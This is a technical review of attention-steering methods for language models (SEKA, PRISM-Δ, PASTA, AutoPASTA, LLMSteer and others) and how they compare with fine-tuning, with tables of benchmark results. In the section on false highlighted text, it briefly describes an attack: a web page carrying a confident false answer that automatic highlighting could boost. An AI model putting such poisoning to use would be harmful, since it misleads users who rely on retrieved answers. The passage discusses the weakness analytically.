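A user without labelled examples should start with a low steering strength. SpotLight's target of 0.1 is the best-supported default, because Venkateswaran and Contractor used it for seven models and every task without tuning it for each. Higher targets gained little on IFEval and hurt results on WildJailbreak. For a constant bias in every head, a reasonable starting point is about 1, close to the M = 3 that gave a fluent and relevant answer about art. PASTA is harder to use without labelled examples, because heads borrowed from other tasks gave the least fluent text.

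The user can then run a few dozen real prompts, raising the bias in steps of about 0.5 and comparing each answer with the unsteered one. The lowest strength that produces the requested behaviour is the safest choice. Answers that repeat the instruction, skip the question or drop facts from the unsteered answer are signs of too much steering, and a person can recognise them without an answer key. If the instruction applies only in some cases, as a refusal rule does, the trial also needs prompts to which it should not apply, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would appear to succeed.

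## Experiments that vary which text is highlighted

In most tests of attention steering, the researchers already know which text matters. For example, Venkateswaran and Contractor highlighted the supporting facts in HotpotQA. A user with a long document often doesn't know where the answer is, and a program that looks for it can pick the wrong passage. Fewer experiments cover cases where the relevant text is unknown or the wrong passage is highlighted.

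### Highlighting a whole region

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* also varies the highlighted text in its 30-passage retrieval test. Unsteered models tend to miss the answer when it lies in the middle of the input, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". A response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer within 60 tokens.

When SEKA highlighted only the middle passages, roughly the 5th to the 25th, accuracy there rose enough to turn the usual dip into a peak. When it highlighted all 30 passages, the largest gains usually came at the start or end, and accuracy in the middle sometimes fell, which made the dip deeper. PASTA generally did worse than no steering in all three Qwen3 models tested, whichever of the two sets of passages it highlighted.

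Ge and colleagues repeated the middle-passage experiment with PRISM-Δ and averaged accuracy over seven positions of the answer.

| Model | Unsteered | SEKA | PRISM-Δ | PRISM-ΔV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5% | 49.1% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7% | 50.3% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.1% | 60.9% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44.4% | 47.7% | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.6% | 55.6% | 54.4% | 55.6% |

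Five of the seven positions lie inside the highlighted region, which is about the right proportion if the answer is equally likely to be in any of the 30 passages. But a search engine usually puts its best match first, so the answer would often be outside the highlight. These averages therefore probably overstate the benefit for search results in their usual order.

The softmax formula shows why highlighting a broad span has only a weak effect. Suppose a head gives each of 30 passages 3% of its attention, the question 5% and everything else 5%. The next table shows the results of applying a multiplier of 10 to different spans when the answer is in a middle passage.

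| Highlighted text | Passage with the answer | First passage | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| The passage with the answer | 23.6% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 22 middle passages | 4.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| All 30 passages | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.5% |

Highlighting every passage barely increases attention to the right one and takes most of the attention away from the question. This may partly explain why PASTA failed, although poorly chosen attention heads could also be the cause. SEKA's boost depends on the query, so it can favour one highlighted passage over another, which a constant bias can't do.

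Reducing attention to the question may itself be harmful. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examined models that answer from retrieved documents and found that when they answered wrongly, the question's tokens attended too little to one another in early layers. It proposes strengthening attention among the question's tokens in those layers and weakening attention to the documents, which is the opposite of highlighting the documents throughout the model.

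### AutoPASTA: the model picks the sentence

AutoPASTA works in three steps:

1. The model receives the question and the text, with a request to copy out the sentence that supports the correct answer.
2. A small separate model turns this sentence and every sentence of the original text into vectors, and the software picks the original sentence with the most similar vector. This corrects small copying errors.
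3. The model receives the original prompt again and answers it, while PASTA highlights the chosen sentence with its usual multiplier of 100.

For HotpotQA, the software finds a separate sentence for each fact needed to answer a question. When asked for the length of the tidal estuary that the town of Branford lies on, Vicuna-7B answered "Long Island Sound" without steering and "110 miles" with AutoPASTA.

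Zhang and colleagues compared AutoPASTA with ordinary prompts and with prompts that repeated the chosen sentence after the text. They used HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google, and always supplied the passages that contained the answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary prompt | Sentence repeated | AutoPASTA, heads chosen on the other dataset | AutoPASTA, heads chosen on the same dataset |
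|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 5.9 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 18.1 | 14.0 | 21.9 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.6 | 32.6 | 41.2 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.1 | 52.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, Natural Questions | 30.0 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 50.9 |

Repeating the sentence hardly helped the Llama models and hurt Vicuna, while steering attention to the same sentence helped in every case. The choice of heads made a large difference, and the heads chosen on a dataset were not always the best ones for that dataset. For Llama 3 8B, the heads chosen on HotpotQA worked better on both datasets, and for the 70B model the heads chosen on Natural Questions did.

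Exact match probably exaggerates how much steering improved the models' understanding of the text. Llama 3 70B surely finds the answer in a supplied passage more than 30% of the time, but exact match gives zero to a full sentence containing the right date. On a more lenient metric that measures word overlap, the model scored 54.2 without steering and 63.3 with the better set of heads steered. Some of the gain may therefore come from shorter answers.

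With Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, highlighting the entire text raised exact matches from 42.6% to 54.9%, and highlighting only the chosen sentences raised them to 58.1%. Almost four-fifths of the gain therefore came without selecting sentences. A constant bias on the whole text doesn't change the ratios of attention between its sentences in each steered head, so this part of the gain must come from shifting attention to the text from the rest of the prompt and the answer so far.

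That doesn't necessarily contradict PASTA's failure with 30 highlighted passages, because the AutoPASTA test used only passages needed for the answer, whereas 29 of the 30 passages in the other test were distractions. When Zhang and colleagues added four passages that a search system ranked as relevant to each question in Natural Questions, Vicuna's exact matches fell from 5.9% to 2.5% without steering and from 15.4% to 6.8% with AutoPASTA. The gain from steering therefore shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 4.3.

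*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives the model more control over the selection. The model writes down which parts of the context it needs, and the software temporarily hides the rest. Unlike AutoPASTA, this reduces the number of stored keys and values the software has to read. However, text that the model wrongly leaves out has no influence while it is hidden.

### LLMSteer: choosing tokens without seeing the question

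AutoPASTA runs the model twice for each question, and the second run can't use prefix caching. Many services use this technique to answer numerous questions about the same document, keeping its keys and values in memory instead of recomputing them. AutoPASTA highlights different sentences for different questions, which changes the document's hidden states, so the stored keys and values are no longer valid. In *LLMSteer*, Gu, Yao and colleagues measured 2.04 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to process a 5,000-token document on two GPUs, compared with 0.039 seconds to process only a new question.

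A simpler fix than a new method is to apply the bias only when the question and answer tokens attend to the document, as COMPASS does for the newest token. The document's keys and values then stay the same, so the service could reuse them for every question, although it would still need the first run to find the sentence.

LLMSteer instead chooses the tokens before any question arrives. The model reads the document twice, each time after a differently worded instruction to answer from the given text. For each reading, the software adds up the attention that every token receives from all positions and heads in each layer, and lists the top k tokens for that layer. It then multiplies the attention weights of tokens on both lists. Gu and colleagues reason that a token that ranks high in both readings is probably important.

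This rule favors early tokens because the causal mask lets them receive attention from more positions than late ones, which raises their totals. The first token, usually an attention sink, probably appears on nearly every list, and the published algorithm has no step to remove it. LLMSteer may therefore be strengthening sinks as well as important words, and changing attention to the sink can alter accuracy by itself.

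Gu and colleagues tested LLMSteer on 100 examples from each of three datasets. It raised the word-overlap score of Llama 3.1 8B by about 10% on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, and by 12.5% on TriviaQA. It also beat AutoPASTA on those datasets, by about 7% and 11%. LLMSteer answered 1.4 to 4.8 times as fast as AutoPASTA and about 7 times as fast as Llama 3.1 70B, but the 70B model scored higher than LLMSteer on both datasets.

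On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the steered 8B model scored higher than the 70B model. The two instructions tell the model to output only the answer, so it can't write out its working. If the 70B model had the same restriction, the comparison doesn't measure its normal arithmetic ability.

A version of LLMSteer that took the question into account gained less than the version that ignored it, and Gu and colleagues conclude that steering doesn't need the question. The experiment is too small to settle this, and they haven't yet separated the effect of steering from that of reading the document twice. In contrast, *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), which briefly trains a model on selected parts of the prompt before it answers, reports that parts the model selected using the question worked better than parts selected by question-free measures, such as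 how hard the text was to predict. Rare names and unusual formatting are hard to predict whether or not they are relevant to the question. Since this method trains on the selected text instead of steering attention to it, the two results don't directly conflict.

### Retrievers and other selectors

Search software, called a retriever, can also choose the text to highlight. Ge and colleagues tried three retrievers with PRISM-Δ on Qwen3-4B. BM25 matches words, while Contriever and BGE-M3 compare meanings using learned vectors. Recall is the share of the correct span that the retriever found.

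| Task | Selector | Recall | Accuracy | Gain over no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | BM25 | 58% | 86.4% | 6.6 points |
| Bias in Bios | Contriever | 68% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |
| Bias in Bios | BGE-M3 | 76% | 90.9% | 11.1 points |
| Bias in Bios | Correct span | 100% | 92.4% | 12.6 points |
| 30 passages | BM25 | 48% | 47.9% | 2.4 points |
| 30 passages | Contriever | 62% | 49.4% | 4.0 points |
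| 30 passages | BGE-M3 | 72% | 50.3% | 4.8 points |
| 30 passages | Correct span | 100% | 51.4% | 6.0 points |

The best retriever kept 88% of the possible gain on Bias in Bios and 81% with 30 passages, which is encouraging for users who can't mark the text themselves. But recall doesn't measure how much irrelevant text a retriever selects, so a retriever that highlighted everything would have perfect recall.

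The results for 30 passages are harder to interpret. Highlighting the "correct" span gives 51.43% accuracy, exactly the same as highlighting the whole middle region. Ge and colleagues may therefore have treated that region as the correct span, instead of the one passage with the answer. If so, recall in the lower half of the table measures how much of the middle region a retriever selected, which has little to do with whether it found the answer passage.

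Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, trained a small model to select important text and put tags around it in the prompt of a larger, frozen model. The small model scores each token and, in question-answering tasks, marks at most 15% of the text. During training, it tries four sets of marks for each example and learns to favour those that lead the larger model to better answers. This training requires the right answers for thousands of examples, but no labels showing where the evidence is. The small model's marks overlapped with human-marked evidence by up to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

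Li and colleagues edit the prompt rather than the model's attention, so their method works with models available only through a website. Their selector could also supply spans for attention steering. They also tested deleting everything outside the chosen text, which resembles steering with an unlimited bias. Deletion helped with product recommendations, where a few purchases in a long history matter, but hurt performance on HotpotQA, where the model needs the text that connects two facts. Even with a good selector, a moderate boost is safer because the model can still read the rest of the text.

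The structure of a computer program can show which parts of its text matter. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) studied programs deliberately made hard to read by renaming variables and adding useless statements. The programs still did the same thing, but the changes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting their output from 76.5% to 64.0% on one dataset.

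Rong and colleagues' method, CodeSteer, starts from the value the program prints and traces back through every statement that could affect it. In a program that counts the ways to choose 2 items from 3, it selects the inputs, the loop and the result, but leaves out dummy variables that never reach the output. Steering towards the selected statements often restored accuracy to about its level on the readable version. They acknowledge that the selection can be incomplete or noisy, because the analysis doesn't run the program and can't determine which branches will run.

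### Partly wrong and irrelevant highlights

Ge and colleagues measured the effect of highlighting errors by replacing some of the correct tokens in the highlighted selection with irrelevant ones from the same prompt. They used Qwen3-4B on Bias in Bios, where the model scores 79.8% without steering.

| Irrelevant tokens in the span | Accuracy with PRISM-Δ | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
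| 0% | 92.4% | 100% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 97% |
| 10% | 91.4% | 92% |
| 15% | 90.7% | 86% |
| 20% | 89.8% | 79% |

Replacing a fifth of the span reduced the gain by about a fifth, so a user doesn't have to mark text very precisely. But this is a mild error, since at least 80% of the right tokens remained highlighted. A selector that picks the wrong sentence highlights none of the right tokens and takes attention away from them. For example, if a head has 10% of its attention on the wrong sentence and 10% on the right one, a constant bias with a multiplier of 10 changes those shares to 52.6% and 5.3%.

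Venkateswaran and Contractor left the effect of highlighting unimportant or adversarial text to future work. The closest tests use models that read both images and text. *DyCo-RL* (2026) took 200 wrong answers in which people had marked each error as a mistake about either the image or the text. It then had the model continue from an error with more attention on the image or on the text. Boosting the input that the error was not about generally corrected the fewest answers, fewer than boosting the relevant input at random points in the answer.

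Highlighting random tokens can also appear to help. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026), a paper on reducing false statements about how objects in an image relate to each other, changed the influence of random image tokens as a control. The score rose slightly, though less than with the tokens the method chose. A gain over the unsteered model therefore doesn't prove that a selector found the right text. AutoPASTA and LLMSteer would be easier to judge if their tests also highlighted random sentences or tokens, with the same total length and boost as the selected text.

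### When the highlighted text is false

CounterFact counts an answer as correct when it agrees with the highlighted statement, such as the claim that Kevin Garnett now plays baseball. The near-perfect scores of SEKA and PRISM-Δ show that steering can make a model answer from invented facts almost every time. This is useful when the prompt contains newer information than the model's training data, but it makes the answer wrong when the prompt contains a mistake.

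A steering bias multiplies the attention weight of a highlighted sentence by the same factor whether the sentence is true or false. It also reduces the influence of other passages that might contradict a false sentence. Without steering, what the model learned in training sometimes prevents it from repeating an error, but strong steering largely removes this protection.

A rough calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Let d be the probability that the document is right and k the probability that the model's own knowledge is right, and suppose their errors are independent. The document alone is right on a share d(1 − k) of questions, and the model's knowledge alone on a share k(1 − d). Making the model trust the document more often helps if the first share is larger, which simplifies to

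$$d > k$$

So steering towards a document helps only if the document is more reliable than the model on the questions being asked. Suppose the model's own knowledge is right 90% of the time. The next table uses the CounterFact results for Qwen3-4B, which followed the highlighted statement 45% of the time without steering and 99% with SEKA. It counts only questions on which either the document or the model's own knowledge is right, but not both.

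| Reliability of the document | Only the document is right, per 100 questions | Only the model's knowledge is right | Correct without steering | Correct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 18 | 13.5 | 8.1 |

The less reliable document is right four times out of five, but steering with it still turns more than five correct answers per 100 questions into wrong ones. Real models may resist well-known falsehoods more than this calculation assumes, and the CounterFact prompts encourage the model to believe the invented fact by presenting it as current.

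Automatic selectors could make the problem worse because they select text for relevance rather than truth. A retriever will score a false sentence highly if it answers the question directly, and AutoPASTA's model can judge the sentence only against its existing knowledge. *MUDDLE* (2026) notes that search results are rarely clean and that misleading documents lower answer quality even without steering. Someone could try to deceive a system with automatic highlighting by writing a web page with a short, confident and false answer, which the system might then boost.

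A benchmark can hide this kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues give an example from Natural Questions in which the question is when the Continental Congress voted to adopt the Declaration of Independence. The passage dates the resolution for independence to July 2, 1776, and the Declaration to two days later. Without steering, Vicuna-7B correctly answered July 4. With AutoPASTA, it answered July 2, which the benchmark counted as an improvement because it matched the reference answer.

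## Experiments that compare steering with fine-tuning

Direct comparisons of attention steering with fine-tuning are rare, because designers of steering methods usually test them against prompting or one another. Venkateswaran and Contractor, for example, did not fine-tune a model on the task for comparison, and neither did Ge and colleagues. Most of the evidence therefore comes from less direct experiments, such as those in which researchers trained the steering itself or steered something other than attention.

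### A constant bias against LoRA

Silva, de Domenico and colleagues (2024) directly compared steering with fine-tuning in *Pay Attention to What Matters*. Their method, GUIDE, adds a constant bias to the attention logits of any text the user puts between special tags. It has no step for selecting heads, so it is almost the same as InstABoost, which appeared nine months later.

The prompt was "Summarize in French" followed by a web text, and the texts varied in length. The highlighted span was the instruction. Without steering, only 29.4% of Mistral-7B Instruct's summaries were in French. A bias of 2 (a multiplier of 7.4) raised this to 60.4%. Writing the instruction in capitals or putting "Important:" in front made little difference.

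Silva and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on the task with LoRA and tracked its accuracy during training. Steering did better until LoRA had trained on about a million tokens. That took only about eight updates of 128,000 tokens each, and the learning rate was still rising through its ten-step warm-up. A million tokens is about 500 examples if a text and its summary together take up 2,000 tokens. A developer who has several hundred good French summaries, or a larger model that can write them, would probably do better with LoRA on this task.

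At a bias of 2, the steered summaries were about as good as the unsteered ones. Silva and colleagues scored the French summaries by their similarity to those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the steered version scored higher 49% of the time. At a bias of 5, it scored higher only 38.5% of the time. The smaller Gemma 2 2B wrote only 0.2% of its summaries in French at a bias of 5, compared with 59.8% at a bias of 2 and 43.4% without steering.

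This comparison with LoRA tests only one instruction, so a fine-tuned model that always summarises in French would get a perfect score. A fairer test would also ask both models for summaries in English and German. Steering the fine-tuned model as well would show whether the gains from the two methods are cumulative.

In Dong and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 Large, their attention term helped much less after fine-tuning on the full training set than after fine-tuning on 10 examples. This suggests that steering improves a fine-tuned model less when the model has been fine-tuned on more data.

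### How many examples training needs

Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, show in more detail how the amount of data matters. Their method, AHR, multiplies each attention head's output by 1 + β, with one β per head learned from labelled examples. This changes how much each head contributes but not which tokens it attends to. AHR is therefore a very restricted form of training. In Qwen3-8B, it learns 1,152 numbers, compared with 479,232 for the smallest version of LoRA.

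Oikarinen and colleagues tested four models on six classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and attempts to get round a model's safety rules. The next table shows the average accuracy across all six tasks and the accuracy on one of them, recognising web addresses used for phishing.

| Training examples | All tasks, LoRA | All tasks, AHR | Phishing, LoRA | Phishing, AHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
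| 10 | 68.3% | 75.0% | 66.8% | 79.4% |
| 20 | 73.6% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 82.1% |
| 30 | 77.3% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| 50 | 80.7% | 81.3% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 82.7% | 88.0% | 87.4% |

AHR is clearly better with 10 examples, and LoRA is slightly better with 100. LoRA learns hundreds of thousands of parameters, so it can easily overfit when there are so few examples. AHR can only turn existing heads up or down, which protects it from overfitting but also limits what it can learn. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that some heads already respond to the patterns in web addresses, so the model only needs to rely on them more. With 100 examples, changing one of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2 1B raised accuracy on phishing by about 2 points, and changing five raised it by about 4.

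All the scores in the table come from training on prompts that contained ten examples each. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained on one example at a time, accuracy on film reviews and phishing was about 10 points lower, and no method beat an untrained model with examples in its prompt. A user with ten labelled examples therefore has reason to try them in the prompt before training anything.

Restricted training can also outperform full fine-tuning when there is much more training data. *TOAST* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2023) adapts a frozen image classifier to new tasks, such as distinguishing bird species or car models. It runs the classifier once and compares each output token with a learned vector that represents the task. It then sends the relevant tokens back through trained layers, adds the result to the input from which each attention layer computes its values, and runs the classifier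 again. On five tasks with about 10,000 training images each, TOAST averaged 86.2% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for full fine-tuning and 79.8% for LoRA.

Shi and colleagues call TOAST attention steering, but it differs from highlighting a span in a prompt because it needs labelled data, trains about 15% as many parameters as the whole model has, and edits values instead of logits. Their results show that redirecting what a frozen model already computes can work better than changing its weights. But on photographs of house numbers, with 1,000 training images, TOAST scored 76.3%, compared with 81.9% for LoRA and 85.1% for full fine-tuning. The classifier had learned from photographs of objects, so it may have lacked features for reading digits, which redirecting attention could not add.

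### Steering models that developers have already trained

All of SpotLight's gains were on instruction-tuned models, so instruction tuning leaves errors that extra attention to the instructions can correct. Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on Vicuna and concluded that it can complement instruction tuning.

Ge and colleagues' results for base and instruction-tuned models allow a more exact comparison. The next table combines the two sets for Qwen3-8B.

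| Task | Neither | Instruction tuning alone | Steering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 76.2% | 83.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| CounterFact | 39.0% | 54.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Pronoun changing | 98.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Combining steering with instruction tuning scored highest for all three models on all three tasks. Steering a base model beat instruction tuning alone in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Qwen3-4B on pronouns, where instruction tuning scored 0.3 points higher.

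These numbers don't show that steering could replace training. In Bias in Bios and CounterFact, the highlight usually marks the answer, and the instruction-tuned model doesn't get the highlight. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to handle many kinds of requests, whereas Ge and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each task.

Steering should be compared with a model fine-tuned on the same labelled examples that the steering method used. Ge and colleagues used 500 examples to choose the settings for Bias in Bios and another 500 for pronouns, and they set aside 5,000 for CounterFact. Those are enough to fine-tune a model with LoRA. In CounterFact, the new fact always comes in a statement about what is currently true, so the fine-tuned model could probably learn to prefer it from a few hundred examples. Steering might still work better on new kinds of conflict, where the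 wording doesn't show which statement is right and the user has to mark it.

### What instruction tuning does to attention

Steering may help instruction-tuned models less on some tasks because instruction tuning changes where a model attends. Luo and Chatziafratis (2026) measured this change in *Lend Me Your Eyes*. They gave a model a text followed by a question and recorded how much attention each word of the text received from the position where the answer would begin. One text was a customer's message: "It's really confusing, how exactly are you determining your exchange rates?" They asked what the customer either felt or needed.

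The question comes after the text, so the causal mask prevents it from changing the text's hidden states. The question can change only how later tokens attend to the text. Luo and Chatziafratis measured this change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of attention weights. If a text had two words and their weights went from 70% and 30% to 40% and 60%, the change would be 0.3.

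In six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 families, the change was close to zero in the first half of the layers and rose at 40% to 70% of the model's depth. It was much smaller in every layer of the four base models tested. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning largely creates this way of reading a text.

The experiment measured attention to the text when an instruction was given, but not attention to the instruction itself. Luo and Chatziafratis also gave the base models the same chat format as the instruction-tuned ones, so part of the difference may come from special markers that a base model has rarely seen. One base model, Llama 3.1 8B, shifted its attention when the question about a news article changed from the article's topic to its location, so instruction tuning isn't always necessary for this shift.

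If their conclusion is right, instruction tuning teaches a model to pick out the relevant words for each request, roughly as the user of a steering method does by hand. Steering then corrects the model when it picks badly.

Luo and Chatziafratis used the learned attention in an embedder, a second model that turns a text into a single vector so that software can search or group texts by meaning. This gives a rough comparison of steering with training. Their method, Attention Relay, multiplies the embedder's weight on each word by the language model's weight and rescales the result. In embedders that use attention to combine the words, this is the same as adding a separate bias to each word's logit.

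One of their embedders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was trained with instructions but can also run without them. The next table compares its scores without an instruction, with relayed attention, and with the instruction in its input as in training. The last column gives the relay's gain as a share of the gain from the instruction.

| Test | No instruction | Relayed attention | Instruction in the input | Share of the gain |
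|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group news by topic or by country | 55.9 | 64.6 | 68.4 | 70% |
| Group texts by type of event | 59.1 | 63.5 | 67.3 | 54% |
| Match messages by emotion or by need | 100 | 142.6 | 190 | 47% |
| Group texts by type of entity | 42.7 | 49.5 | 58.1 | 44% |
| Group texts by type of relation | 54.4 | 57.6 | 63.4 | 36% |
| Compare sentences, with a new instruction for each pair | 0.0 | 18.2 | −1.7 | – |

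On the message test, a model that ignores the question scores 100 and one that always follows it scores 200. Relayed attention gave roughly a third to two-thirds of the benefit that the embedder got from using its instruction training. On the last test, relayed attention did better than the trained mode, which failed. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that developers train embedders with one instruction for a whole task, so the embedder learns to shift all the vectors for that task together and doesn't pick out different words in each text.

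This experiment compares steering with fine-tuning less directly than the French summaries do. All three columns use the same trained weights, and the relayed attention comes from Qwen3-1.7B, which is itself instruction-tuned. The relay therefore still depends on training, because it transfers the results of one model's training to another.

Luo and Chatziafratis used better controls than most steering experiments do. When they shuffled the weights among a text's words, or used the weights from a different text, at most about a third of the gain remained, so the gain depends on the particular words that the language model attends to. The gain also depends on whether the text names what the question asks about. For four of the five embedders in their main comparison, the gain in grouping news by country was two to six times as large when the article named the country as when it only implied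 it.

### Steering and training applied to one fault

Some experiments use steering to find out whether misplaced attention causes an error, and then train the model to correct it. Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tinted Frames* with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They asked a model the same question in three forms: open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the part of the image that showed the relevant object received 19% of the attention for open questions, about 12% for yes-or-no questions and about 13% for multiple-choice questions. Models that answered the open question correctly often got another form of it wrong.

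To test whether the loss of attention caused the errors, Fan and colleagues ran the model on the open question and measured its attention. They raised the attention in the other two forms of the question by the ratio between the measurements. In one version, they raised attention to the whole image. In the other, they raised it only for the relevant object, which they located with boxes from the dataset, and kept the image's total attention the same. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on V*, which asks about small details in large photographs, and on GQA, a more general test.

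| Test and form of question | More attention to the whole image | More attention to the relevant object |
|---|---|---|
| V*, yes or no | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| V*, multiple choice | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| GQA, either form | about +0.2 | about +1.3 |

Fan and colleagues then used prompt tuning to correct the model's attention. They kept the model's weights frozen and trained eight vectors, which they added to the end of each yes-or-no or multiple-choice prompt. The training data were 10,000 questions about images, which another model rewrote in all three forms. The vectors were trained both to produce the right answer and to make the attention to the image resemble the attention for the open form of the question.

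The trained vectors raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on V* from 67.0% to 69.5%. This 2.6-point gain is close to the 2.9 points gained by steering towards the relevant object in multiple-choice questions. The two figures come from different versions of V*, each with only a few hundred questions, so comparing them can't settle which approach is better. The trained vectors improved all five models that Fan and colleagues tested on V*, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

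The practical difference is larger than the measured one. Steering towards the relevant object was the only version that clearly helped on GQA, but it needed the object's location from the dataset. Steering towards the whole image needed no location, but it did need a first run on the open form of the question. Once trained, the vectors needed neither, so they could help with a new photograph in which nobody had marked anything.

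Fan and colleagues also trained the vectors with each goal alone, and averaged the accuracy on four tests.

| Training goal | Average accuracy | Accuracy on V* |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.5% | 67.0% |
| Right answers only | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| Attention only | 60.8% | 64.0% |
| Both | 64.0% | 69.5% |

Training on right answers alone produced almost no improvement, so nearly all of the gain came from the attention goal. This supports the view that misplaced attention was the problem. But the same model's score on a test of false statements about images fell from 71.5% to 68.8%. Prompt tuning is also a weak form of training. With LoRA, the model might have learned more from the answers alone to the same 10,000 questions, so that comparison would be useful.

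*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes a similar training goal for text, used when a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training. During fine-tuning, special tags mark the conflicting statements, and the training objective includes a term based on the attention that later tokens give them. An adjustable weight limits this term so that the model doesn't learn to rely too much on conflicting statements. A model trained this way would be a good comparison for SEKA or PRISM-Δ on CounterFact, since all three aim to make a model use a new fact in place of an old one.

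### Activation steering against fine-tuning

Activation steering has been compared with fine-tuning more closely than attention steering has, but it acts on hidden states instead of attention. Its results show what changing a frozen model's computation can achieve in general, but we can't use them to predict how well a bias on attention logits would work.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) tests steering on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The model has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of whether it is true. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid although its conclusion is true. Language models often accept such arguments. They also reject valid ones with absurd conclusions, such as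 that dolphins live in the desert.

Maraia and colleagues paired each syllogism with an abstract version with letters in place of words, such as "All X need Y". For each of several middle layers, they trained a small network that takes the hidden state for the ordinary version and predicts a hidden state like those for abstract syllogisms with the same validity. To steer the model on a new syllogism, the software first runs the model without steering to get these predictions, then runs it again and mixes them into the hidden states.

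For comparison, they fine-tuned the models with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest directions in the original weight matrices. They scored each model by multiplying its overall accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and common sense agree and those where the two conflict. A model with 80% accuracy overall, but 90% on the first kind and 70% on the second, would score 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 64%.

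They trained both methods on English syllogisms and also tested them in six widely used languages, such as French and Chinese, and in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The table below shows the three models that have results for both methods in all languages.

| Model and language | Unsteered | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 50.8 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 51.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
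| Mistral-7B, English | 30.2 | 96.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six widely used languages | 42.9 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, six widely used languages | 43.9 | 89.0 | 93.4 |
| Mistral-7B, six widely used languages | 30.0 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 55.2 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 47.0 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 47.6 | 53.0 | 53.7 |

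In English the two methods are about equal. Maraia and colleagues list English scores for three more models, and each method scores higher on three of the six. The largest difference is 8 points in favour of steering on Mistral-7B. The smaller differences are less reliable, because Maraia and colleagues fine-tuned the three models in the table on one split of the data but averaged the steering results over three splits. Asking the models to reason step by step was much less effective than either method, bringing Qwen2.5-7B to 81.7 and Mistral-7B to only 34.3.

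In the other languages, fine-tuning did better in five of the six comparisons. On the three models tested with both methods, fine-tuning averaged 85.4 to steering's 83.5 in the widely used languages, and 66.9 to 63.8 in the other three. Maraia and colleagues report higher averages for steering than for fine-tuning, 85.6 to 85.4 in the widely used languages and 68.4 to 66.9 in the other three, but their averages cover six models for steering and only three for fine-tuning.

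The steering in this experiment was learned from labelled syllogisms, so a user with a new task and no data couldn't apply it. The training may explain why it came so close to fine-tuning, while the simpler activation methods that Guardieiro and colleagues tried did worse than a plain instruction. As a side effect, stronger steering lowered accuracy on factual questions more than on questions about logic and algebra.

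Activation steering can also improve a model that has already been fine-tuned. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) reports that steering after SFT raised accuracy on question-answering tasks. Steering also raised accuracy after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

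## What fine-tuning can change that steering cannot, and the costs of each

Some differences between steering and fine-tuning follow from how the two methods work. Attention steering changes only the weights a head uses to average the value vectors. In the four-token example, where every value is (1, 0) or (0, 1), a bias can make the head's output (0.50, 0.50), but never (1, 1) or (0, −1). Fine-tuning can produce all three outputs because it can change the matrix that produces the values.

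### What the frozen model has to supply

Later layers respond to the changed average, so a steered model can write text it would not have written otherwise. But those layers use the same matrices as before, so steering depends on abilities the model already has. LLaMA-7B, for example, could already write JSON before PASTA made it use the format more often.

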